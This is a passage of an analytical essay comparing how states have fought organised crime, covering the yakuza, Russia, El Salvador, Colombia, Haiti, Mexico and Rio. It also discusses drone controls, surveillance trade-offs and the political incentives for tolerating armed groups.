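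Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023) credits both the law and the ordinances with the yakuza's decline, but the timing suggests that the ordinances did more. Police counted about 91,000 members and associates in 1991 and about 81,000 in 2009. *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence* reports a police count of 17,600 at the end of 2025. The yakuza's numbers therefore fell about 11 percent in the 18 years before the ordinances spread and 78 percent in the 16 years after. Some of the people no longer counted may still be members who have stopped admitting it. Analysts quoted by DW also point to ageing members and to young people who no longer want to join.

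The yakuza had advertised openly, with offices and business cards, because a known name made their threats believable. Members now can't rent a flat because of that name. People can easily boycott an organisation that depends on its reputation, but not a group they can't identify.

### Giving customers an alternative

In the 1990s, Russian businesses paid gangsters for protection because they had nobody else to turn to. In *Property Rights in Post-Soviet Russia* (2017), the political scientist Jordan Gans-Morse argues that many later switched to lawyers and courts, even though the courts had improved only modestly, and that much of the change came from the businesses themselves. A firm that hides its income can't safely take a dispute to a judge, because the other side can expose it. After 2000 the government cut tax rates, including a flat 13 percent income tax from 2001, and more firms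 paid what they owed. Those firms could then go to court and needed gangsters less.

In Sicily, voluntary groups help business owners refuse extortion demands and put confiscated Mafia property to public use. GI-TOC, the research organisation behind the Ukrainian drone exercise, says these groups are part of the reason the Mafia no longer has the tacit support it once had. Paoli thinks such indirect measures have achieved less than arrests. Medellín's experiment with extra city officials had no effect on average, which also suggests that better services alone rarely dislodge a group that is already established.

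The two approaches probably depend on each other, since shopkeepers who refuse to pay need police who will respond when they call, and police need shopkeepers' testimony to arrest collectors.

### Hiring the violent men

Russia also dealt with its private protectors by bringing many of them into the legal economy. It legalised private security companies in 1992 and had more than 10,000 of them by the end of the decade. Some gang leaders now owned factories and banks, so they wanted the state to protect their property. Others went to prison. Police arrested Vladimir Kumarin, the former leader of St Petersburg's Tambov gang, in 2007, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 2009.

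Under Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, serving police and security officers increasingly took over the protection business from gangsters. Russians had long called protection by officers a "red roof" and protection by gangsters a "black roof". Gans-Morse found that by the late 2000s firms worried less about gangsters than about officials, who might open a false criminal case to seize a company. By Tilly's test, the state had replaced many racketeers with its own. It had still regained control, because the remaining protectors drew a state salary that they could lose.

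States that pay violent men can still lose control of them. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict, led the Wagner company, which the Russian state funded and allowed to recruit from prisons. In June 2023 he sent his men towards Moscow, and stopped only after a negotiated deal. He died in a plane crash two months later. Colombia instead disarmed more than 30,000 paramilitaries between 2003 and 2006, but some of their commanders later founded the Gulf Clan, now one of the country's most powerful criminal groups. Early modern kings slowly solved the same problem by making life at court more valuable to nobles than a private army.

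### El Salvador's mass arrests

Over three days in late March 2022, El Salvador's gangs killed 87 people. On 27 March the legislature, at President Nayib Bukele's request, declared a state of emergency, which it has renewed monthly. The emergency measures suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest, let police hold people for 15 days without charge instead of three, and let officials intercept communications without a warrant. Within three years police and soldiers had arrested more than 85,000 people, about one in every 70 residents.

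Homicides in El Salvador fell from about 1,150 in 2021 to 495 in 2022 and 114 in 2024, according to the government. The true total is higher, because the official count leaves out people killed by the security forces and probably some whose bodies turned up in hidden graves, but no plausible correction would cancel the fall. Shopkeepers and bus owners who had paid MS-13 and Barrio 18 for years say the collectors have stopped coming. No other recent campaign has done as much so quickly to reduce private taxation and private rule-making, the signs of erosion that matter most.

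Most of the decline in murders came before the mass arrests, however. The number had already fallen by 83 percent from about 6,650 in 2015. The Salvadoran news site El Faro reported that Bukele's government had secretly given imprisoned gang leaders better conditions in return for fewer murders, and in December 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on two officials for negotiating with them. Bukele denied it. El Faro concluded that the March killings followed the collapse of the deal. If so, the gangs could choose how many people to kill until the arrests ended their ability to do so.

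Many of the people arrested had nothing to do with the gangs. Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran organisation Cristosal documented arrests based on tattoos, anonymous calls or a person's neighbourhood, and police officers described daily quotas. In November 2024 Bukele said the government had released about 8,000 innocent people, roughly a tenth of everyone arrested by then. Nobody knows how many more innocent people remain in prison. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody, some with signs of torture. A 2023 law allows judges to try hundreds of defendants together. Bukele's allies had already replaced the country's top constitutional judges in 2021, and in 2025 they abolished presidential term limits, so Salvadorans have fewer ways to defend themselves against a state that no gang can now challenge.

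In the 1920s, Mussolini's government tried to suppress the Sicilian Mafia. Its prefect Cesare Mori imprisoned thousands of people without trial, many of them innocent, and the Mafia returned after he left. Italy's Mafia convictions of the 1980s and 1990s took longer to achieve but have had a more lasting effect, perhaps because trials and witnesses identified the organization's important members.

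Other countries would find El Salvador's campaign hard to copy. Salvadoran gangs lived on small payments, so they could not outspend or outgun the state. If Mexico arrested the same share of its population, it would have to lock up about 1.8 million people, roughly seven times the number already in its prisons and ten times Prieto-Curiel and colleagues' estimate of total cartel membership.

### Controlling drones

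Disarming criminals directly has worked less well than any of these methods. Italy controls guns much more tightly than the United States does, yet Istat, the national statistics office, reports in *Homicides* (2025) that all 19 victims of mafia-type murders in 2024 were killed with guns. But Reuters' *Italy's white collar mafia is making a business killing* (2024) reports more than 700 Mafia victims in 1991, and the state reduced that number without removing the guns.

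Drones may be easier to control because criminals don't make most of the ones they use. CSIS argues that governments should target suppliers before pilots, since Latin American groups mostly adapt commercial drones, and the Chinese company DJI makes about 70 percent of the world's commercial drones. Intelligence agencies don't yet know much about how the drones reach the cartels. Most of the parts are also used in hobby drones, so controls on them affect many harmless buyers. Ginn and Goodwin would also regulate critical components, though they see skilled people as the better target.

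Registration helps mainly by sorting harmless drones from suspicious ones. Suppose 100 drones fly near a prison in a month and one is smuggling. If 90 percent of the harmless ones broadcast their owners' identities, guards have about 11 suspicious drones instead of 100. The United States, the European Union and Japan require such signals from many drones, and Mexico requires owners to register any drone heavier than 250 grams.

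Manufacturers have also used software to keep drones out of restricted areas, but in November 2025 DJI announced that it would replace these blocks with warnings. Paterson and Khalil (2026) note in *The ungoverned sky* that determined users could disable the blocks anyway, and want the governments of large markets to agree on common standards and ban drones that don't meet them. A month after DJI's announcement, American regulators moved to bar its new products, but they did so on separate security grounds, and the ban applies only in the United States.

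Mexico has also raised the punishment for criminal drone use, and FIU reports prison terms of 53 years. For a pilot with a 1 percent chance of conviction, that averages about six months in prison, the same as a five-year term with a 10 percent chance. CSIS warns that without progress against organised crime, such laws may be "little more than political posturing".

Jammers, which block the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, are the usual defence for a base or a stadium. Colombia has bought them for military bases and plans a national anti-drone shield. But CSIS points out that jamming whole rural districts would cut off residents' phones and interfere with aircraft. Each system covers only a small area, a disabled drone may fall on someone, and some equipment would probably end up with cartels. Australia bans almost everyone from owning jammers. In the European Union, generally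 only the police, the armed forces and other state services may use active defences.

Stopping drones is harder for police than for soldiers. The Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* describes a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, which explains that officers must avoid hurting bystanders and preserve the drone as evidence. Companies design most equipment for civilians or armies, and European forces depend on American and Asian suppliers. Europol wants police to build up their own drones and robots. Germany is giving its police and soldiers more power to stop drones, and the United States extended such powers to state and local police in December 2025. The EU's planned "drone wall", meant to stop Russian drones rather than those used by criminals, had stalled by March 2026 for lack of coordination and political support.

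Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures reduced attacks by criminal groups. Some governments attack gangs with drones instead, but Ginn and Goodwin advise against it. Haiti hired a private company led by the American security executive Erik Prince to help coordinate its strikes, which made it even harder to tell who was responsible for them. Gang leaders there promised to buy drones too.

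Autonomy would further weaken jamming as a defence, because jamming breaks the link between a weapon and its operator, which an autonomous weapon doesn't need. Authorities would then have to shoot the weapon down, shelter people from it, or find its owners before they use it.

### Surveillance as the price of security

Finding the owners in time requires surveillance. Wittes and Blum call for more of it, arguing that people who fear attack from anyone at any time aren't free, so a government that can detect attackers may protect liberty as well as limit it.

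Reason's *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket* takes the opposite view. It mocks a thought experiment in which billions of people carry nuclear weapons in their pockets, and argues that the experiment shows how Washington has come to view the spread of technology "with a distrust bordering on panic". The disagreement is largely about how many people would use such power. Americans' long experience with guns suggests that the great majority would not, but a weapon that worked at a distance and left no trace might tempt more of them.

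Rare attackers are also hard to find in a large population. If 100 of 10 million adults were planning an attack, a system that flagged 99 of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other people would produce about 10,100 names. The police would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people to find the 99 attackers.

A gang that taxes people is much easier to find than a lone assassin. A gang that collects monthly from 50 shops takes 600 payments a year. If each payment had a 0.5 percent chance of coming to the police's attention, the police would have about a 95 percent chance of learning of at least one (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). Groups that rule people have to deal with them repeatedly, so a state can discover private rule without watching everyone, though it may need to watch far more people to stop a lone assassin.

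Surveillance of the Mafia was narrower than the surveillance that Wittes and Blum's critics fear. The American wiretap law of 1968 requires a judge's warrant, evidence that other methods won't work, and a new order to continue past 30 days. Agents also have to stop listening when the conversation becomes irrelevant. Even so, FBI agents recorded thousands of conversations in cars, restaurants and social clubs. El Salvador dropped the warrant requirement, and its citizens have no independent court to complain to.

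### Which tools need people

Some of these tools would lose force if groups needed fewer people, while others would work about as well as before.

| Tool | What it relies on | If machines replace gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of whole organisations | Members who talk, to police or on a bugged phone | Weaker for murder, much the same for extortion |
| Mass arrests | Members whom police or neighbours can recognise | Much weaker against a small, little-known group |
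| Barring business with the group | A name that customers know | Strong against a mafia, useless against strangers |
| Licensing companies, seizing assets | Money, property and firms | Little change |
| Courts and police that people can use | Customers who would rather not pay a gang | Little change |
| Hiring violent men | Men who want a salary and can follow orders | Fewer to hire, but harder to find |
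| Controls on drones and parts | Suppliers who obey the law | More important |

Autonomous weapons could make it cheaper for a state to hire away an armed group's people. In the earlier example, the gang replaced 30 gunmen with five technicians at a third of the cost. A state that knew who the five were could offer them the same pay and leave the gang with machines that nobody could maintain. The gang could look for others, but technicians take longer to replace than gunmen.

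Mass arrests would lose the most effectiveness against groups that use cheap autonomous weapons. Salvadoran police could fill prisons quickly because the gangs had tens of thousands of members, many with tattoos, who lived among the people they extorted. Arresting one in every 70 residents might easily miss five technicians with clean records who operate such weapons.

Japan already has criminal groups that need few permanent members, even without autonomous weapons. Police call them *tokuryu*, meaning anonymous and fluid. Organisers recruit strangers through social media for a single fraud or robbery. The recruits often don't know whom they are working for, so one who confesses can name almost nobody. Fraud losses, much of them caused by such groups, rose 1.6-fold in 2025 to a record 324.1 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Crimes in Japan Up 4.9 pct for 4th Year of Rise* (2026), while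 the yakuza kept shrinking.

Tokuryu groups steal from people but don't rule them, and their victims mostly pay because they have been deceived. Adnkronos' *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over “Tokuryu” in 2025* (2026) reports that, according to the police, yakuza members have brought some of these groups under their control, and some groups use the yakuza's power and contacts to raise money. Since 2025, Japanese police officers have been able to apply for jobs with these groups under false names, which can put them in contact with a recruiter but not necessarily with the person who pays the recruiter.

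## Where states fail or choose not to act

Private groups that tax and punish people can last for decades when the state is too weak to remove them. They can also last when officials have the means to act but take the group's money or fear its gunmen, or when the state's leaders gain from the group and prefer to leave it alone.

When a hardware shop owner calls the police and nobody comes, she can't easily tell why. The station may have two officers and no car, or plenty of officers and a captain on a gang's payroll. Or the mayor may have won the last election because the gang told people how to vote. A bigger police budget would help in the first case, but it would do little in the second and nothing in the third.

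Cheap weapons mainly make it harder for a state to act. They matter less where officials or leaders don't want to.

### Votes from armed men

Even strong states sometimes choose not to act. In the 1930s mobs in the American South murdered Black people with little fear of punishment. President Franklin Roosevelt wouldn't back a law against lynching because Southern legislators ran the important committees in Congress. If he did, he said, "they will block every bill I ask Congress to pass".

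*The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) studies Colombia, where paramilitaries grew in the 1980s as drug traffickers and landowners organised armed groups against left-wing guerrillas who were kidnapping and extorting them. Most of these groups joined an alliance, the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC), in 1997. One of its leaders, Salvatore Mancuso, later said that the AUC had collected taxes and delivered justice in its territories, and that 35 percent of Congress had been elected there.

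The economists model a governing party that is deciding whether to clear paramilitaries out of a region before an election. It does so if:

net benefit of clearing the region + (value of office × change in the chance of winning) > 0

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 equal regions. Clearing one of paramilitaries is worth a net 2 to the governing party, before counting any lost votes, and another term in office is worth 1,000. Every 10 points of the vote that the party loses in one region reduce its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, a loss of 1. In the north, paramilitaries deliver 80 percent of the vote to the party, which would get 30 percent if people voted freely. Clearing the north would lose it 50 points, worth 5, so it leaves the paramilitaries alone. In the south they also deliver 80 percent, but the party would get 70 percent in a free vote. Clearing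 the south would lose it only 10 points, worth 1, so it goes ahead.

In the model, people under paramilitary control can't reward a party for its policies, so both parties aim their promises at everyone else. Paramilitary regions therefore get fewer roads and schools, which leaves more for a private ruler to provide. A group that wants to take over the whole country is also a dangerous partner, which the economists suggest is why Colombian politicians could tolerate paramilitaries more easily than the FARC.

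### What the Colombian data show

In 2001 AUC commanders and politicians met at Santa Fe de Ralito and signed a secret pact to "refound" Colombia. The paramilitaries then began to control votes. In the town of San Onofre, according to a resident, a commander put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two, and said he would kill those two councillors and some other people if his candidate lost. Elsewhere gunmen collected people's identity cards and voted in their place.

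Acemoglu and colleagues measured the effect using newspaper and police records of paramilitary attacks between 1997 and 2001. They classed the quarter of municipalities with the most attacks per person as having a high paramilitary presence, and tracked voting in every municipality from 1991 to 2006. Many of the new "third parties" had links to the AUC. Third parties averaged 25 percent of the Senate vote before 2001. After 2001 their share rose by about 16 percentage points more in the high-presence municipalities than elsewhere, or by 8 to 12 points after allowing for differences such as poverty, coca growing and earlier political leanings.

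Colombia's Supreme Court, which was largely independent of the government, provided a check on paramilitary influence in politics. By May 2009, almost a third of the country's legislators were under investigation, under arrest or already convicted over links with paramilitaries. Senate lists that drew 10 percentage points more of their vote from areas with a high paramilitary presence had about 14 percentage points more of their senators arrested.

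The study then tests whether the paramilitaries lasted longer where they were useful, using 319 municipalities where they had been active between 1999 and 2001. Álvaro Uribe, whose policies were closer to the paramilitaries' wishes than his rivals' were, won the presidency in 2002. In an average municipality, ten more percentage points of the vote for Uribe were associated with 0.014 more paramilitary attacks per 1,000 people between 2003 and 2005. The difference is modest and could be due to chance.

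The better evidence is that the link between Uribe's vote and later attacks varied with local support for an earlier candidate. Andrés Pastrana, a Conservative, had won the presidency in 1998 with the support of the kind of voters Uribe could expect to attract. The link was about twice as strong where Pastrana's share had been 20 points below average, and it disappeared where his share had been 20 points above average. The model predicts this, because votes delivered by armed men are worth most where a candidate would otherwise lose. The economists found no such pattern when they repeated the test for the years before the AUC entered politics.

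The paramilitaries chose where to operate, so their areas may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure, and some voters may have sincerely moved to the right. Attacks are also a poor measure of control, because a group that nobody dares to challenge needs few of them. Some AUC units began disarming in 2003, so the later figures may partly reflect which ones disarmed first. Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim that Uribe made a deal with the paramilitaries, and he later extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States. The evidence that the paramilitaries delivered votes is much stronger than the evidence that doing so helped them last longer.

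### Crackdowns that make violence worse

A government that does act can still increase the violence. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, Lessing argues that cartels mostly fight the state to influence officials, not to conquer territory. They offer police officers bribes while threatening to kill them if they refuse, an approach known as *plata o plomo* (silver or lead). A crackdown makes it riskier for officers to look the other way, so they can demand larger bribes. Cartels then have more to gain from frightening officers into accepting less.

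Whether cartels attack the police depends on how much they lose by doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking saves a cartel 30 a year in bribes, and that it loses 40 a year to arrests and seizures whether or not it attacks. It therefore attacks. If the government raises those losses to 100 for every cartel and bribes go up, attacking might save 50, and there is still no extra penalty for it. Now suppose the government imposes losses of 100 only on cartels that attack and 40 on the rest. Attacking adds 60 in losses and saves at most 50, so the cartel stops, and the government gets less violence with less repression than if it had cracked down on every cartel.

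From 2008, police in Rio de Janeiro began announcing which favelas they would occupy and concentrated their force on gangs that fought back, an approach Lessing calls conditional repression. According to InSight Crime, Mexico's president Felipe Calderón instead promised a war "without quarter" and told the cartels, in effect, that good behaviour would gain them nothing. Lessing reports that, over about six years, crackdowns increased violence between cartels and the state ninefold in Mexico and reduced it by two thirds in Brazil.

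A comparison of two countries can't establish the theory, because the countries differed in other ways. Mexican cartels, for example, were also fighting each other, which gave them extra reasons to kill. Lessing thinks governments seldom adopt conditional repression because separate police forces struggle to coordinate and going easier on a gang that avoids violence looks like a deal with criminals.

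This kind of deal with a gang reduces killing more reliably than it reduces private taxation. A gang that stops shooting at the police may still collect money from local shops, as Medellín's combos do in neighborhoods with little violence.

The police also have to know who broke the rule, so untraceable weapons could push governments back towards the indiscriminate crackdowns Lessing warns against.

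### Haiti

Haiti's state lost most of its capital to gangs with guns. The battle for Martissant, a district on the main road to the south, began in June 2021, according to *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs* (Coto, 2026). Gangs attacked a rival, burned homes and took the police station, and at least 19,000 people fled. A month later gunmen murdered President Jovenel Moïse, and nobody has held the office since. By 2025 the United Nations estimated that gangs controlled about 90 percent of Port-au-Prince.

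IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs were making significant use of drones. Drones therefore did not cause the loss of control by the government, which turned to them to regain it.

Some of the gangs do more than rob. One reportedly demanded about $380 from people travelling through Martissant. ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) reports that police in neighbouring Carrefour had not staffed their station for more than three years, and quotes an expert who said the local gang leader had "a very strong system of internal governance". Elsewhere in the capital, gangs have murdered people who refused to pay or obey.

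Since March 2025 a government task force has attacked the gangs with explosive drones. It includes nearly 200 people from Vectus Global, Erik Prince's company, and operates outside the normal oversight of the police. Its attacks roughly doubled, from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 in the following three months. One strike killed 57 people.

Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch counted 43 adults and 17 children as civilians, about 5 percent of the dead. That share is probably too low, because it depends on who counts as a gang member. The UN says that up to half of the gangs' members are children, many of them forced to join. In August 2026, at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 died in fighting with security forces in one district after a gang forcibly recruited them.

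Ground operations seem to hurt more bystanders than drones do. BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, found that security operations killed or injured at least 95 people with no gang ties between April and June 2026, nine of them with drones. The shares in UN News' *Haiti* (2026) suggest at least 130 such casualties from July to September. The UN also documented 44 executions or attempted executions by police officers, up from 14 in the previous quarter.

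The campaign had not made Haiti much safer by September. At least 1,167 people died violently between July and September, only 6 percent fewer than the 1,247 HaitiLibre (2025) reports for the same months a year earlier. Security forces were responsible for more than half of the deaths and injuries. Gangs that had left the districts of Bel Air and La Saline earlier in the year were gradually returning, and others had spread into the countryside. In the hills at Kenscoff, two gang attacks killed at least 105 people.

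Government forces gained more ground in the autumn. After an attack in October left four Salvadoran soldiers missing, President Bukele sent about 2,500 troops. In November police and Vectus Global began the first major operation in Martissant since the gangs took it, and police said they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members. On 2 and 3 December a joint force that included the Salvadorans retook a power plant and the coast guard's headquarters in Carrefour.

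The timing suggests that soldiers on the ground mattered more than drones, since twenty months of drone strikes had produced only patchy gains. But the strikes may have weakened the gangs first, and the gangs' alliance, Viv Ansanm, was also breaking up. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) reports that drones helped police take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, citing a cleric who also doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had just taken.

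More troops wouldn't solve the remaining problem in Haiti, which is that gangs have powerful backers. *Report offers new insight into Haitian gangs as general election looms* (Coto, 2026) describes findings by UN experts that politicians, businesspeople and security officials back gangs when it suits them. A new municipal commission in Cité Soleil included at least one active gang member. Romain Le Cour of GI-TOC expected each gang leader to offer politicians territory, access to voters and protection for their property in return for rewards after the vote. The AUC made much the same offer in Colombia. In October, UN News reported that the authorities had postponed the elections indefinitely. This delays the bargains, but politicians and gangs still have reason to make them.

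### Mexico's contested areas

In the state of Michoacán, too, private taxation came before armed drones. By about 2011 a cartel called the Knights Templar was charging lime and avocado growers for what they sold. Like Sicily's lemon growers, they had a valuable crop and no police they could trust. In February 2013 some of them took up arms, and they soon drove the cartel out of many towns. The federal government couldn't easily replace these self-defence groups, so in 2014 it enrolled many of their members in a rural police force. Some of the groups later turned to crime.

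Mexico's ministry counted its first drone attacks in 2020. In 2021, the American general in charge of defending North America said cartels operated in ungoverned areas covering 30 to 35 percent of Mexico. He published no method, so the figure is little more than an impression, but the problem he described had taken many years to develop.

In 2023 a New York jury convicted Genaro García Luna, who ran federal security during Calderón's crackdown on the cartels, of taking millions of dollars from the Sinaloa Cartel. A judge later sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. If police protected one cartel while attacking its rivals, their repression depended on who paid them rather than who was violent.

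Mexico's state is much stronger than Haiti's, but in 2026 cartels could still challenge it. After soldiers killed El Mencho in February, members of his cartel blocked roads and burned vehicles across many states and killed members of the National Guard. The government restored order on the main roads within days. By its own figures, murders had already fallen by about 40 percent between September 2024 and the end of 2025, though critics point out that the number of missing people has kept rising. Yet in August, cartels attacked a police station in Zacatecas with explosives.

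Killing cartel leaders gives cartels little reason to behave better, since the leaders remain targets even if their men cause less trouble. It can also start new wars, as the arrests that split the Sinaloa Cartel did. Soldiers can enter almost any town, but in many places no trustworthy local police can take over when they leave. Growers in Michoacán still face extortion. Bernardo Bravo, who led an association of lime growers there and had spoken out against extortion, was murdered in October 2025.

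Drones have probably reduced the state's control in places like Nuevo Caracol, where they helped to empty a village that the state was already failing to protect, but they did not create the cartels' power to tax.

### The raid in Rio de Janeiro

The Comando Vermelho began in a prison in the 1970s and controlled many of Rio's favelas by the end of the 1980s. On 28 October 2025 about 2,500 officers entered two groups of favelas, Alemão and Penha, to arrest its leaders. The gang used drones to drop explosives on the officers. About 120 people died, including four police officers, in the deadliest police raid in Brazil's history. Police arrested about 100 people and seized more than 90 rifles, but the man they most wanted escaped.

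The police didn't stay, and the Comando Vermelho kept its hold on the area. The gang's drones made the raid more dangerous and, at most, gave the state one more reason not to attempt a permanent presence. They didn't keep the officers out, and they weren't the source of the gang's control.

Police and soldiers had already occupied Rio's Alemão favelas in November 2010, and the state government later opened permanent police posts there under the programme that Lessing cites as a success. Shootings fell for a time. But police killed and tortured some residents, and the government was slow to deliver the services it had promised. It ran out of money and declared a financial emergency in 2016, and the gangs regained most of the territory they had lost.

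A raid is cheaper than years of policing and can be more popular. Polls after the October operation found that most people in Rio approved of it, and the governor's ratings rose. Leaders can therefore gain from attacking a gang even when they would gain nothing from replacing it. Under Lessing's theory, such a raid should do little to restrain gangs, because they can't learn from it how to avoid the next one.

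Some politicians have closer ties to armed groups. Serving and former police officers often lead Rio's militias, which charge residents for protection, gas and transport. In 2008 a state inquiry recommended charges against more than 200 people, including elected politicians, some of whom relied on votes from militia-controlled areas. In September 2025 police arrested a state legislator whom they accused of helping the Comando Vermelho obtain weapons and anti-drone equipment.

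### Conditions that separate the cases

The table compares these places with the countries that regained control. The entries are rough judgements, and each covers only the period named.

Good courts weren't essential, since El Salvador broke its gangs without independent judges and Russia's courts improved only modestly. But Italy and the United States relied heavily on theirs. Money alone wasn't enough either. Mexico and Brazil are richer than El Salvador but haven't broken their gangs.

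The clearest difference is that in each recovery, national leaders had come to gain more from breaking the group than from living with it. That is easier to see afterwards than to predict, and part of the evidence that leaders wanted to act is that they did. None of these conditions concerns the price of weapons, but cheap weapons could change some of them, for example by frightening honest police or making a raid look safer than a permanent police post.

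| Place and period | Courts | State's revenue | Police | What leaders gained | Demand for private protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 2021–26 | Barely work | Very low, with foreign support | Too few to hold ground | Some used gangs for votes and business | High |
| Michoacán, 2011–26 | Rarely convict | Adequate nationally, poor in towns | Cartels pay or frighten many local officers | Credit for killing or arresting bosses | High among growers |
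| Rio, 2016–26 | Work, but seldom help favela residents | Strained | Strong in raids, with some corruption | Popularity from raids, votes from militia areas | Moderate |
| Colombia, 1997–2006 | Independent at the top, weak locally | Moderate | Some soldiers helped paramilitaries | Votes from paramilitary areas | High among landowners facing guerrillas |
| Sicily, after 1992 | Strong | Adequate | Specialised and better protected | Public anger made tolerance costly | Lower, though extortion continued |
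| New York, 1980s–90s | Strong | High | Federal agents independent of local politics | Credit for convictions | Mostly in unions and business cartels |
| Japan, after 2009 | Strong | High | Generally reliable | Little to gain from tolerating the yakuza | Falling |
| Russia, after 2000 | Modestly better | Rising | Officers ran protection themselves | Control over business | Shifted to courts and officers |
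| El Salvador, after 2022 | Not independent | Modest | Able to make mass arrests, often abusive | Great popularity | Low, since most victims paid only to avoid harm |
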